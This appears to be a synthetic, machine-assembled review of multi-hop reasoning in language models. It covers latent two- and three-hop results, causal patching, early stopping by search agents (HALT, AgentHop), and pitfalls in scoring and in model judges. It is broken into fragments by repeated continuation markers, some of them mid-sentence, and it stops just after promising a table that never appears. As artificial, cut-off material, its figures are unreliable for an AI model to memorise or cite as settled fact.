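Newer models can do much better when the facts are in the prompt. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each hop that listed every possible entry, such as the physics Nobel laureate for each year, and required an immediate answer. With the question and tables repeated several times in the prompt, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The entries match word for word, so this is easier than reading ordinary passages, but random guessing among so many entries would almost always fail.

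### Recent models without written steps

Greenblatt's main test provides no tables, so the model has to recall each fact. A two-hop question might ask which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. A three-hop question might use one number to identify a US state and then ask for the state's flower. The facts in a question are largely unrelated, so the model is unlikely to have memorised a link between the first and the last. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

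Some prompts also contained filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Filler says nothing about the answer, but it gives the model more tokens to process before it has to reply. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

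GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, so Gemini 3 Pro's scores are a large improvement. Many of Greenblatt's questions are similar in form to the SOCRATES questions that use a year as the bridge. For example, some ask who won a Nobel Prize in a year that the model must first work out. The questions and models differ too much for a direct comparison with the SOCRATES result, but numerical bridges no longer seem nearly impossible.

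Missing facts probably explain few of the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason before answering. Familiarity seems to matter for some models. With filler, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions about better-known facts, though Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. The service might still have hidden some reasoning. Greenblatt puts the probability that this greatly inflated Gemini's scores at a little under 10%, partly because the model did no better than chance on four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have helped.

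Filler tokens nearly doubled Gemini's three-hop accuracy, even though they add only parallel computation and no extra layers. This complicates the idea that models fail because they run out of layers. Perhaps the additional positions give the model more chances to recall a fact early enough to use it.

None of the models Greenblatt tested got beyond three hops when they had to recall the facts themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model from later in 2026, answers some four- and five-hop questions without written steps. It passes information through its layers in a loop, as Zhang and colleagues' modified model does, but the loop may not be the reason it succeeds.

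Smaller models still do poorly on multi-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of different designs on general text and tested them on two-hop questions about birth years. Most scored near random guessing. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, began to show some ability, and it mostly vanished when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

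### From decoding to cause

A probe can show that a hidden state contains "John Lennon", but not that the model uses the name to reach the answer. The model may produce the name as a by-product of reading "Imagine" and get the answer through a direct link that bypasses it. Failing to find the name is also only weak evidence that it is absent. When the models Biran and colleagues tested answered correctly, the final token's state must have contained the answer by the last layer, but Patchscopes found it in only 71% to 86% of cases. A probe that misses some of these answers presumably misses some bridge entities too.

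To show that a state inside the model causes its answer, researchers have to change the state and observe what happens to the answer. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) did this with filler tokens in the open model DeepSeek V3. They took pairs of questions that required adding the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died, and copied what the model had stored at the filler tokens of one question into the other.

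The donor's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler therefore carried information that affected the result. But the model usually didn't switch to the donor's answer, so other parts of the prompt must have mattered too.

Decoding and intervention are most useful together. In another task, the model had to add two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When it answered correctly, the logit lens showed one number early in the filler, the other later, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them. Transplants limited to the positions where the numbers appeared had most of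 the effect of a full transplant, which makes it more likely that the model was using those numbers. But the two facts don't depend on each other, so this task doesn't include the step from a bridge to a second fact.

A successful repair is weaker evidence about what went wrong, since back-patching may correct an answer because the bridge was late, because early recall was weak, or because the change happened to favour the right word. A more specific test would replace the state for John Lennon with that of another musician, taken from a question about a different song. If the model then named the other musician's spouse, it must be using the bridge. If it still answered "Yoko Ono", that would point to a direct link, provided that the bridge's identity wasn't also stored at another token.

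## Search agents that answer too early

After every search, a search agent has to decide whether to answer or keep looking. If it stops too soon, it answers with a hop missing, but if it continues too long, it runs unnecessary searches and collects passages that may mislead it. One strong match can easily look like enough evidence to answer, such as a passage that names the Lewiston Maineiacs' arena when the question is how many people the arena can seat.

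In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) measured how often this happens by running a small search agent on three datasets and checking after each search which hops it had evidence for. After the first search, it had evidence for at least one hop on 77% of HotpotQA questions, 73% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 42% of MuSiQue questions. But on 32%, 41% and 71% of the questions, respectively, it still lacked evidence for at least one hop when its search ended.

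### A stopping rule that checks every hop

HALT is a stopping rule that works with an existing agent without changing how it searches. It starts from a list of claims, one per hop, that the evidence has to support. For the Maineiacs question, the claims might be that the team played at the Androscoggin Bank Colisée and that the Colisée seats 3,677. After each search, a second model, the verifier, compares every new sentence with every claim. It labels the pair MATCH if the sentence supports the claim, PARTIAL if the sentence is on the right subject but doesn't establish the claim, and NULL if the sentence doesn't help.

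Each claim keeps the best label it has received so far. The agent stops as soon as every claim has a MATCH. A search might go like this:

| Search | New sentence | Claim about the team's arena | Claim about the seating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team played its home games at the Colisée | MATCH | NULL |
| 2 | The Colisée is in Lewiston | MATCH | PARTIAL |
| 3 | The Colisée has 3,677 seats | MATCH | MATCH |

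A rule that required only one match would have stopped after the first search.

Roh and Han obtained the claims in two ways. "Gold" claims come from the datasets' own records of the supporting sentences, so they already contain the bridge entity. A real agent wouldn't have these claims. "Generated" claims come from a small language model that is given only the question, before any search. Unless that model has memorized where the Maineiacs played, it can't name the Colisée, and its second claim, about the arena's capacity, has to be vaguer. A sentence about the Bangor Auditorium might then be labeled a MATCH. The verifier judges each claim separately, so the two matches may be about different arenas. Roh and Han acknowledge that the claims stay fixed during the search and suggest rewriting them as evidence comes in.

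### Searching too long and stopping too soon

The agents in these tests were Qwen2.5 models from 2024 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used Self-Ask, a method in which a model breaks a question into follow-up questions and searches for each. An agent could search up to eight times. Each search returned three sentences from the passages that came with the question, so the evidence was always available.

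On 78% to 88% of questions, depending on the dataset, the 3-billion-parameter agent ran until it reached its limit. With gold claims, HALT cut the number of searches by 45% on HotpotQA, 37% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 20% on MuSiQue, and exact match changed by no more than 1.5 points. With generated claims, the reductions were only 18%, 17% and 2%.

The 7-billion-parameter agent had the opposite problem. It almost always stopped on its own, often before the verifier had found a match for every claim. Roh and Han then made it continue on those questions until every claim had a match or it reached the limit. These are the results with gold claims:

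| Dataset | Stopped before measured coverage (%) | Of those, reached coverage when made to continue (%) | Gain in exact match over all questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51 | 57 | 8.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64 | 49 | 2.7 |
| MuSiQue | 79 | 19 | 4.3 |

On the 511 HotpotQA questions where the agent had stopped before coverage, exact match rose from 0.162 to 0.323. This is good evidence that the agent often stopped searching when it could still have found useful information.

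The first column overstates how often that happened. The MuSiQue figure appears to include 115 questions for which the dataset yielded no claims to check, and without them it would be about 77%. More importantly, many of the flagged questions never reached coverage even after eight searches, so stopping later would not have been enough. On about 29% of all HotpotQA questions, 31% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 15% of MuSiQue questions, the agent stopped early and could have reached coverage by continuing.

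Most of the benefit also seems to come from searching more, rather than from stopping at the right moment. When the agent used all eight searches on the flagged HotpotQA questions, it scored 0.311, only about six fewer correct answers than when it stopped at coverage. The results with generated claims suggest the same. On MuSiQue, only 14 of the 723 flagged questions reached coverage, yet exact match rose by 3.6 points, or more than 30 correct answers. At least half of those gains must have come from questions where the verifier never found full coverage.

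Roh and Han report similar gains with generated claims, 7.1 points on HotpotQA, and take this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on gold annotations. But exactly the same number of questions was flagged with generated claims as with gold ones, which suggests that gold claims were used in both conditions to decide which searches to continue. A deployed agent would have to make that decision without them.

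A separate 3-billion-parameter model, not the agent, wrote the scored answers from the collected sentences, so that every stopping rule could be compared on equal terms. An early stop therefore lowers the score by leaving that model with too little evidence, even if the agent could have answered correctly.

### When the verifier is wrong

The verifier labels about 94% of sentence-claim pairs correctly, but a stopping decision depends on many such labels. A single false MATCH marks a hop as covered for the rest of the search.

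Roh and Han tested the verifier by replacing each question's claims with claims from a different question, which the evidence should almost never support. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the verifier found a match for every claim on 3.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% with the right claims. On HotpotQA, it did so on 19.6%, compared with 67.6%. That 19.6% is a high rate of false positives, though Roh and Han emphasise the size of the drop. The verifier was trained on HotpotQA and had seen 61% of the pages that the test questions needed, which may have made it accept them too easily.

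The verifier can also miss evidence. In its training examples, only the annotated supporting sentence is labeled MATCH, and any other sentence from the same page is labeled PARTIAL, even if it states the same fact. An agent that found the fact in a different sentence would therefore seem to have stopped too soon.

The rule rarely applied when the 3-billion-parameter agent searched all of Wikipedia instead of the supplied passages. HALT found full coverage on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, even with gold claims. Exact match was 0.391 on those questions, against 0.109 overall. But the agent scored 0.359 on the same questions when it kept searching, so the check had mostly picked out questions that the agent could answer anyway. The check could still help an agent decide when to decline to answer, but it saved only 4% of the searches.

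Roh and Han did not test larger models, which may search and stop quite differently.

### Early commitment in larger models

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon et al., 2026) tested 19 models, including several of the strongest from early 2026, on 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. The agent starts from one paper and follows citations to find the answer. Of the questions, 568 require one other paper and 443 require two. Most of the two-paper questions ask the agent to combine findings from two papers that the starting paper cites, so they are closer to comparisons than to chains. Most of the one-paper questions do involve a chain, because the agent has to go through an intermediate paper to reach the one with the answer.

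The agent is limited to 20 turns, 200,000 tokens and 30 points. Reading a section uses five points, and looking up titles, references or section headings uses one, so an agent that has to find the sections first can read at most five. A run that ends without an answer counts as wrong.

Park and colleagues describe how habits differ between model families. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 codex and GPT-5.4 "commit early". Anthropic's Claude models and GLM-5.1 usually write private notes with a tool before they answer, which Park and colleagues call verifying. DeepSeek's models, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Gemini-3 Flash tend to keep reading after they have found the right papers. Park and colleagues describe Gemini-3 Pro as "balanced".

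These labels combine immediate answers given after reading both required papers with answers given while a required paper is still unread. The second kind is the concern for accuracy. A model that has read both papers may have everything it needs, so answering immediately at that point isn't premature. GPT-5.3 codex did so 66% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 2% of the time.

The next table shows how often two such cases occurred among the 443 two-paper questions. In the first, the model read one of the papers and then made no further attempt to find the other. In the second, it read neither paper, though it may have searched for them. The table also shows how accurate the models were on the questions they answered. The counts and percentages follow from Park and colleagues' figures.

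| Model | Accuracy (%) | Runs with no answer (%) | Accuracy when it answered (%) | Stopped after one paper | Read neither paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 89.1 | 4.5 | 93.3 | 19 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 82.5 | 1.0 | 83.3 | 58 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 5.2 | 83.3 | 84 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 6.7 | 83.1 | 37 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6 | 4.4 | 80.1 | 45 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 56.4 | 14.3 | 65.8 | 3 | 30 |
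| Gemini-3 Flash | 54.7 | 31.1 | 79.4 | 9 | 53 |

GPT-5.4 stopped after one paper on 19% of the two-paper questions, GPT-5.3 codex on 13% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 8%. Opus's lower rate reflects better searching more than greater caution. It missed a required paper on 99 questions, compared with 167 for codex. But when they did miss one, the two models were about equally likely to have stopped after the first paper (37% for Opus and 35% for codex).

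A model can also write notes before answering without checking the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never answered without using the note tool first, yet it read neither required paper on 91 questions, more than any other model in the table. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the GPT models, because they can reason internally without calling a tool. Park and colleagues caution that these behaviors depend on both the model and the interface that serves it.

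GPT-5.3 codex scored five points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, nearly all because Opus used up its tokens before answering in some runs. When they did answer, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 83.3% and 83.1%, so the gap doesn't show that committing early makes answers more accurate. A larger token limit would probably narrow the gap, though the unfinished questions may have been harder than average, and Opus would not necessarily have got 83% of them right.

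Searching too long hurt Gemini-3 Flash far more than stopping early did. It stopped after one paper on only nine questions, but almost a third of its runs ended without an answer. It scored higher, at 57.3%, when it had no tools and had to answer from memory.

### Right answers with a paper missing

Early answers on AgentHop are often correct. GPT-5.3 codex missed at least one paper on 167 of the two-paper questions, and its accuracy figures imply that it still got about 127 of them right. That is 76%, not far below the 90% it scored after reading both papers.

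Memory probably explains part of this. Without tools, codex answered 48.6% of all the questions correctly and Gemini-3 Pro 73.4%, presumably because they had learned about many of the papers in training. Park and colleagues removed questions that models could answer from the starting paper alone, but not those that models could answer from memory. The answer options also help, because the right option on a two-paper question usually states a finding from each paper, so a model that has read one of them may be able to rule out the other three.

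The test also rewards guessing. A wrong answer is penalised no more than no answer, and an agent that tries to read a section that would exceed its remaining budget is automatically told to submit its best guess. An agent that answers with a hop missing may therefore be acting sensibly under these rules. A test that penalised wrong answers, or included questions with no answer in the available papers, would better show whether agents recognise that their evidence is incomplete.

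Stopping early is more clearly a mistake when the agent has just read an irrelevant paper. Across the 19 models, runs in which the agent answered within three actions of reading one were 21 points less accurate on average than other runs. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, among the weakest models, answered straight after more than 60% of their visits to irrelevant papers, and both scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Hard questions could make agents more likely both to read irrelevant papers and to answer incorrectly, so early stopping may not account for the whole 21-point gap.

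### What the wrong options could reveal

Each of AgentHop's wrong answers has a different source, so the one an agent chooses could show where it went wrong. GPT-5.4 wrote one from the starting paper alone, one from a related but irrelevant paper, and one from memory, without any paper. An agent that chooses the first may never have looked beyond the starting paper, which would be a clear case of premature attribution.

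Park and colleagues attribute the below-chance scores of ten models without tools to the option written from memory, which is meant to sound plausible to a model that has read nothing. However, they don't report how often models chose each option.

The one worked example is a question about *Reflexion*, a paper on agents that learn from written feedback. It asks how two earlier systems worked and how well they performed. One is WebGPT, which answers questions with a web browser, and the other is SayCan, which plans a robot's actions. Claude Opus 4.6 read the relevant sections on both and answered correctly in eight turns. Kimi-K2.5 first used ten points rereading the *Reflexion* paper. It then read two sections on WebGPT and had only three points left when it tried to read about SayCan. That request was refused, and Kimi chose the option written from memory.

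Kimi answered with a hop missing, but only after 14 turns, so the cause was poor budgeting rather than haste. Both the right and wrong options include the findings that people preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time and that SayCan carried out 74% of its tasks. The right option adds that SayCan planned 84% of them correctly. A model could choose the wrong option without getting any fact wrong, so even a full count of the options chosen would need careful interpretation.

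### What early stopping costs compared with other failures

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* compares early stopping with other failures in the same searches. Its 1,186 chemistry questions need one to four hops. Eleven models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched one to five times for each question. Each search returned ten passages, and the model then either wrote a new query or gave its final answer. A language model judged the answers and compared each search with the known chain of facts.

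Average accuracy was higher when models searched step by step (80.9%) than when they received all the gold passages at once (69.1%). Much of that advantage comes from reasoning in writing. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56.3% to 78.1% when it reasoned step by step over the gold passages, and doing its own searches added only another 3.9 points. Still, the gold passages already contained everything needed, so a good search evidently does more than collect the right passages.

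To study failures, the researchers set aside the questions that each model could already answer from memory. They then measured two properties of each search. Coverage was the share of hops whose main entity or relation appeared in the retrieved text or in the model's interim answers. Support was the share of sentences in those interim answers that a retrieved passage backed up. The figures are average accuracy:

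| Support | Less than 80% of hops covered | At least 80% covered |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 30.6% | 66.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50.6% | 78.1% |
| 0.6 or more | 66.5% | 85.9% |

Coverage made a large difference at every level of support. But coverage is a looser measure than HALT's, because a passage can mention an entity without containing the required fact. That may be one reason models still answered correctly fairly often when coverage was low.

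A model counted as stopping too early if it used fewer searches than the question had hops and also had low coverage or low support. Accuracy was 61.5% when the model stopped too early, compared with 74.2% when it stopped at a suitable point. Searching for longer than necessary hardly affected accuracy, which was 73.2%, but it used more tokens. In AgentHop, by contrast, long searches often ended with no answer. The difference comes largely from the limits, because a model allowed only five searches, as here, has little chance to run out of resources.

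Part of the 12.7-point loss from early stopping is probably due to question difficulty. Every model had to search at least once, so only questions with two or more hops could count as early stops. The other groups also include one-hop questions, which are easier.

GPT-5 stopped early most often, especially on questions with three or four hops. Among the questions it had failed when given the gold passages, it answered many after a single search, regardless of the number of hops, and got about 64% of those right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered after a single search mostly on one- and two-hop questions, and got about 79% of those answers right. Each model had failed a different set of questions, so the difference in accuracy is only a rough guide to which one is better at deciding when to stop.

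GPT-5 cut some of its searches short because it relied on its memory. Of the 390 multi-hop questions it could answer without any passages, it stopped after the compulsory first search on 124 (32%), even though evidence for at least one hop was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did this. Stopping there may be reasonable if the user only wants the answer, because more searching can also introduce errors. On average, once models searched, they gave wrong answers to 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. But stopping early is a failure when the user needs an answer backed by documents, even if the answer is right.

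### Following the wrong compound

A more damaging failure was the distractor latch, in which a search keeps returning to a false lead. Here the false lead was a similar but wrong chemical family, such as benzylic compounds when the question required phenoxyl ones. Accuracy was 84.8% without a latch and 30.9% with one.

A simple damage index multiplies how often a failure happens by how much accuracy is lost when it does. Latches affected between 11.1% of questions for GPT-5 and 24.2% for Mistral Large, an older model from 2024. With an average loss of 53.9 points, they lower overall accuracy by roughly 6 points for GPT-5 and 13 for Mistral Large. Early stopping lowers accuracy by 12.7 points when it happens, so it would have to occur in almost half of all searches to do 6 points of damage, and in all of them to do about 13. On these figures, latching does more harm for most models, though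 the gap may be smaller for GPT-5, which often stops early.

The calculation is rough because it applies the average loss to every model. It also assumes that the latch causes the loss, although an obscure compound could make both a latch and a wrong answer more likely. The two failures can also occur in the same search, so the total loss isn't simply the sum of the two.

To avoid a latch, a model must drop a wrong bridge entity without also dropping the right ones. The researchers counted how often a model left the main entities of its interim answer out of its next query. This was most common in the second search, where GPT-4o did it 47.2% of the time, and became rarer later. They interpret the early peak as models correcting a poor first guess, but it could equally include models dropping a correct bridge entity, and the count doesn't distinguish the two. Comparing each dropped entity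 with the known chain would show which happened.

Many errors would remain even if the agent always stopped at the right time. On average, 87.3% of the wrong answers came from searches that had retrieved the right entity. The model then chose another entity, answered too vaguely or merged several entities into one. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 71.8%, which fits its tendency to stop before finding everything. In 58.6% of all errors, the search had also found every required hop, so HALT would have let the agent stop and give the same wrong answer.

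## Test designs and what each can show

One HotpotQA question asks what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. A fine-tuned model got the year right, but when researchers asked it only for the film, it named *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film and the subject of one of the distractors. The model had probably found "1999" by looking near the words "Guns N' Roses".

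Tang, Ng and Tung (*Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer …*, 2020) give this example. Their test shows something that a score on full questions can't, but like every other design, it has its own sources of error.

### Asking for one hop at a time

Tang and colleagues used a model to split HotpotQA bridge questions in two, then used simple rules to find the bridge entity, which is usually the title of one gold passage and appears in the text of the other. People checked and corrected the results, and discarded questions that didn't need two hops. This left 1,000 questions, each with two sub-questions and their answers. Three fine-tuned models answered every question and sub-question, given the usual ten passages.

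Bhuiya and colleagues later used the same questions to test Llama-2-13B. The table shows the percentage of questions with each combination of results. An answer from the three older readers counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, while an answer from Llama-2 needed an F1 above 0.5.

| Full question | Sub-questions | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
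| Right | Both right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 | 41.4 |
| Right | At least one wrong | 35.1 | 31.8 | 26.5 | 10.7 |
| Wrong | Both right | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 25.0 |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | 37.0 | 33.9 | 43.2 | 22.9 |

The possible-shortcut share, calculated from these figures, is the percentage of correctly answered full questions for which the model got a sub-question wrong. It is about 21% for Llama-2-13B (0.107 / (0.414 + 0.107)) and between 50% and 60% for the older readers.

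The compositionality gap is the percentage of questions that a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it answers correctly. It is 0.25 / (0.414 + 0.25), or about 38%, for Llama-2-13B, compared with 18% for DFGN, 9% for DecompRC and 12% for CogQA. The three older models often got the full question right without answering its sub-questions correctly, while Llama-2 more often answered the sub-questions correctly but failed to combine them.

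Differences in scoring exaggerate the gap in possible-shortcut shares between Llama-2 and the earlier models. Tang and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which accepted an answer with an F1 above 0.8, or above 0.6 if either the answer or the reference contained the other. Under this rule, the possible-shortcut share fell to 49% for DFGN, 38% for DecompRC and 39% for CogQA. Llama-2 was scored with an even looser threshold, so its 21% should not be compared with the original 50% to 60%.

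Some of these cases don't look like shortcuts. The second sub-question has the same answer as the full question, so a reader that finds "1999" by looking for "Guns N' Roses" should get both right. If it misses the second sub-question, it more likely did so because the shorter wording was unfamiliar. A better estimate counts only right answers to the full question where the reader missed the first sub-question and got the second right. Under exact match, these make up 30% to 33% of the right answers for each of the three older readers.

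### The compositionality gap, then and now

Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022, using two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They tested the GPT-3 family closed-book. Larger models improved faster on single hops than on full questions, so the gap did not shrink with size, as *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* recounts.

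Later models show some improvement. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* measured the gap on four kinds of task, with 100 examples of each:

| Model | Gap (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 72 |
| Llama 3, 405B | 39 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 74 |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 49 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31 |

Larger models did better in both open families, but the gains shrank with size, and the gap was no smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 405B than for the 70B model. Unlike ordinary questions, these tasks give ten examples without an instruction, so the model must infer that "Mount Rainier National Park", for instance, should lead to "Washington, D.C." Some failures may therefore come from misunderstanding the task. Two of the four tasks also involve arithmetic or translation rather than two encyclopedic facts.

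Small models still do much worse on very simple chains than on the single hops that make them up. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The models got 19 or 20 of the 20 right on each single hop, but only 11 or 12 on the first wording of the full question. A typical error was to answer with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, though the paper doesn't count these errors.

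The gap depends heavily on whether a model can reason in writing, so a published gap means little without the test conditions. In Greenblatt's closed-book test, Claude Opus 4.5's gap was at most about 3% when it could reason first. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that when Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately, it did worse than Claude Opus 4, which got less than a third of the two-hop questions right even with filler. Opus 4.5's gap was therefore more than two-thirds in that condition.

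The result also depends on the denominator. Meng and colleagues divide by the number of full questions the model got wrong, rather than the number whose sub-questions it got right, and report 14% for Gemma-3-27B with everything in English. Using their denominator raises the figure for Llama-2-13B from 38% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.229), or 52%.

### Why neither measure is pure

Small errors in scoring sub-questions can look like shortcuts. Suppose a model always completes both hops, but the scoring rejects each correct sub-answer with probability *e*, independently. The possible-shortcut share would then be

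1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>2</sup>

even though the model never took a shortcut. If *e* is 5%, the share is almost 10%. An error rate of about 11% would be enough to produce Llama-2-13B's entire 21%. The real rate is unknown, but 11% isn't far-fetched for a threshold on word overlap.

A missed sub-question also doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage for that hop. Meng and colleagues first discarded questions that their models could answer with a gold passage missing. Gemma still missed at least one sub-question for 12% of the remaining English questions it answered correctly. When the questions were in Chinese and at least one passage was in another language, it missed only the first sub-question in 33% of cases.

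They then deleted parts of the input and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. When Gemma had got the first sub-question wrong, the first-hop passage still accounted for at least a third of the combined effect of the two passages. Gemma was apparently using information from the first-hop passage that it couldn't give as a direct answer. That information might have been only a clue to the topic, but Gemma wasn't answering from the second passage alone.

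Lucky guesses distort both measures. If a model knows the sub-answers and guesses the full answer correctly, it appears to have combined the hops, which makes the gap too small. If it guesses a sub-answer correctly, the question counts toward the gap's denominator even though the model doesn't reliably know the fact, which usually makes the gap too large.

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reduces the second problem by counting a question only if the model answers each sub-question correctly and gives consistent, correct answers to several wordings of every fact. The consistency check removed 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed on sub-questions alone. Without it, the overall failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model.

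Even after both checks, three models with similarly stable knowledge had very different failure rates on two-fact questions. Qwen3-8B failed on none of 17 questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12% of 25, and DeepHermes-3 on 47% of 19. The questions ask for the order of two events, so DeepHermes-3's failure rate is roughly what guessing would produce. The result shows that a model may recall two dates and still fail to compare them. It doesn't show whether the model can use a bridge entity to find another fact, because the two dates in a comparison can be recalled in either order.

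Requiring stable knowledge of the individual facts means that each model is scored on a different set of questions. A better model may be scored on harder ones, so its gap could grow even if it became better at combining facts. Reporting the gap only on questions whose facts all the compared models stably know would avoid this, but the sample would be smaller.

The wording of the full question needs checking as well. In the test with 20 short chains, Gemma-3-1B answered 11 correctly on each of two wordings, but only 9 on both, so the result depended on the wording for four chains. Testing either wording alone would have given the same score without revealing this dependence.

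Repeated attempts give firmer evidence. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a maths problem with two intermediate steps. One model solved each step separately in eight out of eight attempts, but failed the full problem eight times even when given the answers to both steps and an outline of the solution. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved it six times out of eight from the same information, so the problem was solvable with that information. Few multi-hop studies test individual failures this thoroughly.

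### When the scoring is the problem

An F1 threshold penalises correct answers that are too long. If the reference is "1999" and a model answers "They performed it in 1999", recall is 1 but precision is only 1/5, so F1 is 0.33. With a one-word reference, an answer of three or more words scores at most 0.5. The threshold also accepts some wrong answers, such as AddDoc's "World's Best Defender".

Scoring answers by F1, which measures their word overlap with a reference answer, can make reasoning look harmful. When Bhuiya and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B to reason step by step, its recall rose from 57.5% to 59.9%, so its answers contained more of the reference's words. But the answers also became longer, precision fell from 51.8% to 46.8%, and F1 fell from 50.8 to 47.9.

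Formatting can distort results in the other direction. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) asked models to answer maths questions embedded in audio and put the answer between tags. Prompting one model, MiniCPM-o, to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 41.7 points when a program read the tags. But the share of replies in the right format also rose by 68.5 points, and when a language model extracted the answers instead, the prompt hardly changed accuracy. Using only the program would have made a gain that was mostly from better formatting look like a large gain from reasoning.

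Some reference answers are doubtful. *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) began with 226 MuSiQue questions and kept only 34 after excluding those with more than one valid answer. Many of the excluded questions may have had alternative names for the same answer, which careful scoring can handle. Other questions can't be answered from their passages. One asks for the spouse of the author of *Queen of the Elephants*. The passages name the author, Mark Shand, and describe Clio Goldsmith, but nothing connects the two. A model can give the reference answer, "Clio Goldsmith", only by guessing or remembering, so scoring against it would reward a shortcut and mark an honest "unknown" as wrong.

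Strict scoring distorts results more when a test requires several right answers at once. Schnitzler and colleagues added an extra step to two-hop questions, such as finding the date three weeks after someone's birth, and asked six related questions about each. They classed GPT-4's reasoning as perfect only when all six answers matched exactly, which happened on 38.7% of 150 examples. A model that got each question right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right on only 74% of examples. They classed another 28.7% as shortcuts because GPT-4 answered the original two-hop question correctly but missed one of its sub-questions. Exact match also decided those cases, so 28.7% is better read as an upper limit on the shortcut rate.

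Two audits suggest how much scoring errors can inflate the number of apparent failures to combine. Yu and colleagues examined 251 failures and found that 28% were scoring or formatting errors. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.5 reviewed the failures and flagged 22% to 29% of each model's for similar reasons. If a quarter of Llama-2-13B's 250 apparent failures were correct answers, its gap would fall from 38% to about 28%. Nobody has audited those answers, so this only indicates how large the correction might be.

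### Can another model do the judging?

A language model used as a judge can accept different wordings of an answer, but it may also be too lenient. In the same maths study, GPT-5.5 and a set of rules both scored 997 responses. GPT-5.5 accepted 12.7% that the rules had rejected, and rejected only 0.1% that the rules had accepted. In about two-thirds of the 34 disagreements examined more closely, the rules or the reference were at fault. In the rest, GPT-5.5 was too lenient, mostly because it gave credit for unfinished work. This leniency is a serious problem for multi-hop tests, because a premature answer is unfinished work. If the correct answer is "Yoko Ono", a judge that accepts "John Lennon, who was married" would hide the failure the test is meant to detect.

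Judging a model's reasoning steps is harder than judging its final answer. Yadav and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini their annotators' instructions and asked it to list the hops in a response, then choose an error category. This was about 20 times as fast as human annotation. Its hop counts matched the annotators' 74% of the time, and its error categories usually matched theirs between 50% and 75% of the time.

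The judge agreed with the annotators on between 73.5% and 92.6% of 2WikiMultiHopQA responses, depending on which model had written them, but on between 46.6% and 78.3% of MuSiQue responses. The higher figures are weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than they seem, because most models completed exactly the right hops in around 80% of their 2WikiMultiHopQA responses. A judge that gave every response that label would also agree with the annotators about 80% of the time. Yadav and colleagues report only raw agreement, without a correction for chance.

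The judge is too unreliable to measure small differences on MuSiQue, where there are more errors to classify. If it disagrees with people on a quarter to a half of the labels, a gap of a few points between two models' rates of, say, missing hops could come entirely from the judge. Researchers can still use it to find responses worth reading, or correct its totals with a sample labelled by people.

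### What a drop does and doesn't prove

Most other tests change the evidence or the stopping point and compare two scores. DiRe and the unanswerable twins in MuSiQue remove evidence, CRiT-QA combines invented facts with false chains, and HALT makes an agent keep searching. In the table, a "drop" means the score is lower under the condition in the second column.

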